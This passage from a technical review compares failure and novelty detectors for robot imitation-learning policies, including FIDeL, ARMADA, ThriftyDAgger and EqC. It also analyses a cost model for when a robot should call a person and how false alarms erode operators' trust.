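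1. An image network turns each patch of the camera image into a list of features. FIDeL compares these with the average features at each moment of the demonstrations, scaled by how much they normally vary. It pairs up the patches by optimal transport, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. The cost of the best match over all moments is the anomaly score.
2. A conformal threshold for each patch and moment determines which patches are unusual. FIDeL flags the frame if their share exceeds a level that the user chooses.
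3. A vision-language model receives a description of the task, the matching demonstration frame, the current frame and a map of the unusual patches. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure, and only a failure leads to an alarm.

The first stage uses a general image network, not the policy's embedding, so it may react to a passer-by who does not affect the policy. A score on the policy's own features might raise fewer false alarms on the same recordings.

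Rolland and colleagues evaluated the first two stages twice on the soldering recordings. They first counted every anomaly as something to detect, then counted only failures and treated harmless anomalies as normal. The alarms were the same both times, but the true negative rate was 23 percent lower in the second count because alarms on harmless anomalies now counted as false. With the vision-language filter added, the system reached a true positive rate of 85.8 percent and a true negative rate of 74.8 percent, though the filter also discarded a few true failures.

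These rates are per frame, and rates per attempt can be very different. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a nearest-neighbor score on a policy's embeddings. In a task where the robot hung a mug on a holder, the score correctly stayed below its threshold in 93.9 percent of the steps, but it did so throughout an attempt in only 32.1 percent of the successes. FIDeL gives a false alarm on about one normal frame in four. Those frames could be concentrated in a quarter of the attempts or spread across all of them. The published rates don't show which is closer to the truth, so they are a poor guide to how often FIDeL would interrupt a robot.

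The filter can only remove alarms. If a failure looks familiar in the first two stages, it never reaches the vision-language model. FIPER has a similar limit, because it requires two signals and so misses a failure that triggers only one. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that presses the right buttons in the wrong order. Each frame may match some moment of a demonstration, and the score does not check the order of the frames.

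### Further reasoning instead of a stop

A robot need not stop when a scene looks partly unfamiliar. In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) give a vision-language-action model three options before it moves: carry out the task, reason about it first, or decline it.

Izzo and colleagues base the choice on a feature-density score. They combine image and instruction features from the model, fit three Gaussians to the features from successful attempts, and measure a new input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian. A small network converts this distance into one of the three responses, "act", "think" or "abstain". They trained the network on recorded outcomes, using successes as examples of "act" and failures as examples of "abstain". For "think", they made artificial examples by mixing the features of successes and failures.

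If the network selects "think", the model describes the objects in view and works out intermediate goals. The system adds this text to the instruction and computes the score again. If the result is "act", the robot proceeds; otherwise it stops. The "think" step runs at most once per attempt and delays the first movement by about 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds when the robot acts directly.

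In simulation, Izzo and colleagues tested two models, SmolVLA and π0, in 720 attempts each. Of 682 stops, 641 prevented a failure. On a real arm, 34 of 40 stops prevented a failure. The next table breaks these totals down by condition and shows how often the policies failed without the system. The simulation rows are sums over both models, calculated from the published results.

| Condition | Failures without the system | Stops | Stops that prevented a failure |
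|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: position or task changed | 466 of 480 (97%) | 431 | 415 (96%) |
| Simulation: environment changed | 166 of 240 (69%) | 128 | 122 (95%) |
| Simulation: original scenes, altered objects or rewording | 171 of 720 (24%) | 123 | 104 (85%) |
| Real arm: familiar tasks | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0 | – |
| Real arm: unfamiliar objects nearby | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 | 11 (73%) |
| Real arm: unfamiliar targets or ambiguous instructions | 28 of 30 (93%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

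Most of the stops in simulation came from conditions in which the policies almost always failed. A random stop there would have been right 97 percent of the time, so these stops show only that the system recognized the condition. The third row is much better evidence, because the policies failed in only 24 percent of those attempts, yet 85 percent of the stops prevented a failure. Part of this accuracy comes from telling hard tasks from easy ones, since more than half of the 123 stops fell in one group of long tasks. On the real arm, the stops were barely more accurate than random stops within the same condition would have been. It is also harder to know whether a stopped attempt on the real arm would have failed, because nobody can repeat an attempt exactly.

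The extra reasoning helped somewhat despite the unnecessary stops. Successes rose by 23 for SmolVLA and 48 for π0. On the real arm with unfamiliar objects nearby, they rose from 11 of 30 to 15 of 30, and the robot succeeded in every attempt it carried out.

In a comparison using π0 in changed scenes, the system had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for a version of SAFE and 0.75 for logpZO. Only the first two learned from recorded failures. This supports the earlier theoretical argument that a density score becomes much more useful once someone has checked its values against outcomes. However, the system bases its decision on only the first image.

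### Novelty and risk as separate reasons to call a person

Another response is to hand control to a person, who finishes the task or brings the robot back to a safe position. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues proposed doing this when a situation is either novel or risky. They measured novelty by how much several policies trained on different samples of the data disagree about the next movement, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will not complete the task. They added risk because some familiar situations, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf, leave little room for error.

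The trials tested both triggers on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The demonstrator took over whenever the system requested help, and the policy learned from these corrections.

| Reason for calling | Human movements per training attempt | Success without help afterwards | Success with help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
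| Risk only | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Either | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The combination's policy clearly did best without help, but it also learned from more human movements. The risk estimate determines both when the robot calls for help and when the person hands back control, so removing it shortened the corrections. In the last column, which relates more directly to alarms, calling for novelty alone came close to the combination and calling for risk alone did much worse, though 20 attempts per version leave a lot of uncertainty. Novelty was a reasonable trigger in this task, but the measure used is not a feature-density score. The robot also received exact positions instead of images, so a tablecloth could not have affected the measure.

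*ARMADA* is closer to the monitors discussed so far, because an embedding distance determines when a robot calls a person. Its score, FLOAT, is the optimal-transport distance between the whole attempt so far and the closest demonstration. On two real tasks, Yu and colleagues compared FLOAT with the nearest-neighbor score, which uses only the current moment.

| Task | Score | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm |
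|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug | FLOAT | 78% | 18% |
| Hanging a mug | Nearest neighbors | 71% | 68% |
| Pouring marbles | FLOAT | 98% | 9% |
| Pouring marbles | Nearest neighbors | 87% | 57% |

FLOAT caught more failures with far fewer false alarms. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its use of history, which distinguishes brief excursions into unfamiliar states from lasting ones. Both scores measure novelty, so a designer can apparently avoid many false alarms without adding a separate estimate of failure. FLOAT still raised a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug and then succeeded. It also reacted late to some early errors.

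Over three rounds of use and two of retraining, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA. It fell by 8.8 points with Sirius, an older system in which a person must watch the robot constantly. The alarm is only one difference between the systems, because ARMADA also moves the robot back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. In a separate test, the policy improved noticeably less without this step. The trial therefore shows that a team can run robots with an embedding-based alarm, but not how much of the improvement is due to the alarm.

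### Takeovers as training data

Zhang and colleagues designed a more controlled trial for EqC. Their alarm score measures how far the step-by-step refinement of an action chunk departs from the pattern learned from demonstrations. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold on three passes in a row, the robot stops and a person completes the task. The recording of the takeover, called a recovery episode, is then added to the training data.

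The policy was first trained on 18 demonstrations of stacking three blocks and had a success rate of 0 percent. After each set of six recovery episodes, the researchers retrained it and tested it in 20 attempts without help. They repeated the experiment three times. A second task, folding a garment, started at a success rate of 25 to 30 percent and needed only 12 recovery episodes.

| What triggered the takeover | Block stacking, after 30 recovery episodes | Garment folding, after 12 recovery episodes |
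|---|---|---|
| EqC's score | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Diff-DAgger's score | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| A skilled operator's judgment | 58.3% | 55.0% |

All three arms of the trial had the same initial demonstrations, number of recovery episodes, number of rounds and retraining procedure. The operators also used the EqC policy, so the first and last rows should differ only in the choice of when to take over. The Diff-DAgger arm used a different policy, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the garment task with Diff-DAgger's score on the EqC policy, and the result was again 81.7 percent. In the stacking task, the recovery episodes in the EqC arm contained 14 percent more frames than those in the Diff-DAgger arm and 6 percent more than those in the operators' arm. This difference in human data seems too small to explain the results, and in both tasks every EqC run ended above every run of the other two arms.

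Surprisingly, the skilled operators chose the least useful moments. They may have stepped in when failure looked obvious, whereas the policy could have learned more from moments when it was struggling less visibly. The trial cannot test this explanation. It also had no arm with takeovers at random moments, which would have shown how much any of the three triggers contributed. No arm used a feature-density score, so we can't tell whether a novelty alarm would have done as well as EqC's or worse than the operators. The researchers did not report how many takeovers were unnecessary. They measured what the policy learned from the alarms, which doesn't reveal how many were false, because even a false alarm may produce a useful demonstration.

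*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for using novelty to choose training data. Its method calls the expert whenever the copying error of random network distillation exceeds a threshold, and returns control to the policy after the error has stayed low for a set number of steps. The paper compares this method with Lazy-DAgger and Ensemble-DAgger, which both rely at least partly on disagreement between the expert's actions and the policy's.

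| Task | Measure | Novelty | Lazy-DAgger | Ensemble-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | Success rate | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Racing game | Handovers | 368 | 3,437 | 2,785 |
| Maze | Success rate | 72% | 58% | 63% |
| Maze | Handovers | 1,214 | 1,238 | 2,871 |

In a third task, with a simulated running robot, using novelty gave a slightly better result than Lazy-DAgger but needed 708 handovers instead of 312. In all these tests, the expert was a program. In a smaller test of the racing game with a human expert, using novelty led to about the same success rate as letting the person decide when to take over, and the person no longer had to watch the whole drive.

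These tasks suit a novelty score because the policy receives positions, speeds and distances, nearly all of which matter for its actions. Biré and colleagues name camera images with random distractions as an unsolved problem. Their method still has an advantage over a monitor that never updates its stored embeddings, which can raise an alarm at the same tablecloth every day. They retrain the novelty score along with the policy, so a harmless change should stop triggering alarms after a few takeovers.

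### When an alarm is worth raising

Whether a false alarm matters depends on what it costs and what a correct one saves. Let p be the probability that the attempt will fail if nobody steps in, s the chance that stepping in prevents the failure, H the harm that a failure does, and c the cost of an interruption. Calling a person is worthwhile if

p s H > c, or equivalently p > c / (sH)

Suppose a call takes one minute of the owner's time, cleaning up a broken mug takes ten, and the owner arrives in time in half of the cases. The alarm is worth raising if the probability of failure exceeds 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20 percent. The earlier estimate counted only unnecessary stops, whereas this one counts a minute for every call. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts, a perfect novelty detector had a precision of 30 percent, so its alarms are worthwhile even though 70 percent of them are false. If the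 policy improved so that only 10 percent of attempts in novel scenes failed, the same alarms would take more time than they saved.

Now suppose the mug holds boiling water and a spill is as bad as 1,000 lost minutes. The required probability drops to 0.2 percent, which seems to justify almost any alarm. But the robot in the example also fails in 10 percent of familiar attempts, far above 0.2 percent, so the owner should supervise every attempt and the novelty alarm is useless. If novelty is the only information available and a person can help equally well in both kinds of scene, it changes the decision only when

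r₀ < c / (sH) < r₁

where r₀ and r₁ are again the failure rates in familiar and novel scenes. Danger alone therefore does not justify a novelty alarm with many false positives. The robot must also be very reliable in familiar scenes. If it spilled boiling water in only 1 of 10,000 familiar attempts but in 1 of 100 novel ones, calling the owner in every novel scene would be sensible, although 99 percent of the alarms would be false.

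Sometimes the only harm an alarm prevents is lost time. When Izzo and colleagues changed object positions or tasks, SmolVLA often ran for more than 150 seconds before failing, and stopping early reduced the average time by 96 percent. In such cases H is small, and a stop is worthwhile only if it causes little disruption or is usually right.

The chance s depends on when the alarm comes, and it is zero once the mug has broken. Repeated alarms also take more time to handle. OpenVLA's probe gave roughly three warnings per attempt with clean images, and at one minute each, handling them could take more time than the task is worth.

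Hoque and colleagues split the cost of interruptions into two parts. If a robot calls C times per attempt, each change of control costs the equivalent of L steps, and the person then makes I movements, the total burden is

C (L + I)

During training on the ring task, SafeDAgger, an older method, called for human help 3.89 times per attempt, for a total of 19.8 human movements. ThriftyDAgger called 0.88 times, for 43.6 movements. ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden if each switch to human control takes more effort than about eight movements. It easily would for a person who has to stop cooking and find the controls, but might not for an operator who is already at them.

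The same arithmetic applies to a filter such as FIDeL's. Suppose the novelty detector in the 1,000-rollout example raises 200 alarms, 60 correct and 140 false, and a filter removes 112 of the false ones and 3 of the correct ones. The filter avoids 115 interruptions but lets 3 failures through. If calling a person in time always prevents the failure, the filter is worth using unless a failure is more than about 38 times as bad as an interruption, as it is with boiling water.

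When the owner also wants training data, each takeover has an additional value v, and the condition becomes p s H + v > c. The alarm can then be worth raising even if p is small. The value v is highest early on, when the robot has few demonstrations, and shrinks as similar recordings accumulate. The term c may also fall if an AI agent takes over instead of a person, because an unnecessary call then takes robot time but interrupts nobody. In one run of the garment task, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human expert with an agent based on GPT-6 Astra that had first practiced on the real robot. After six of the agent's recovery episodes, the policy's success rate rose from 30 percent to 100 percent (20 out of 20 attempts).

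### How people respond to repeated false alarms

The cost rule treats s as fixed, but people may respond less often or more slowly after many false alarms, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this happens in workplaces when designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event. Most alarms are then false, so operators lose trust and react later or not at all. In the mug example, if the chance of a timely response fell from 50 to 25 percent, the required probability of failure would double from 20 to 40 percent. An alarm with 30 percent precision would no longer be worthwhile, even though its accuracy had not changed.

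The size of the effect is uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings, and others in which compliance stayed about the same across false-alarm rates. In its own second experiment, people ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. These results may not apply to someone supervising a robot from another room, who may have no quick way to check on it, whereas drivers can see the road for themselves.

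Experiments with robot operators are closer to the question but measure somewhat different things. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) had people direct a team of robots in a search-and-rescue task. Operators who saw all the alarms noticed both robot failures and victims faster than those without alarms, but the area searched and the number of victims found did not differ.

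Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game, which stood in for other work that needs concentration.

| Method | Interruptions | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people did better at both jobs and reported less frustration than with SafeDAgger. The number of interruptions can't be the whole explanation, because LazyDAgger interrupted people only slightly more often than ThriftyDAgger, yet they found far fewer pairs. LazyDAgger's interruptions took up more of their time, with 219.5 human movements in total compared with 179.4 for ThriftyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues did not separate necessary interruptions from unnecessary ones. Each session lasted only 350 steps, and a loss of trust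 might take days to develop. None of the takeover trials measured whether people began to ignore novelty alarms.

*Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that a robot can often behave anomalously without failing. It suggests showing the operator every alarm at first, then training a simple model on the ones the operator dismisses to silence similar alarms later. The mug robot's owner would dismiss the tablecloth alarm a few times and then stop hearing it. These dismissals would in effect be outcome labels for novel scenes, which a score fitted only to successes lacks. But an owner who no longer trusts the alarms may dismiss them without looking at the robot, which would make the labels unreliable.
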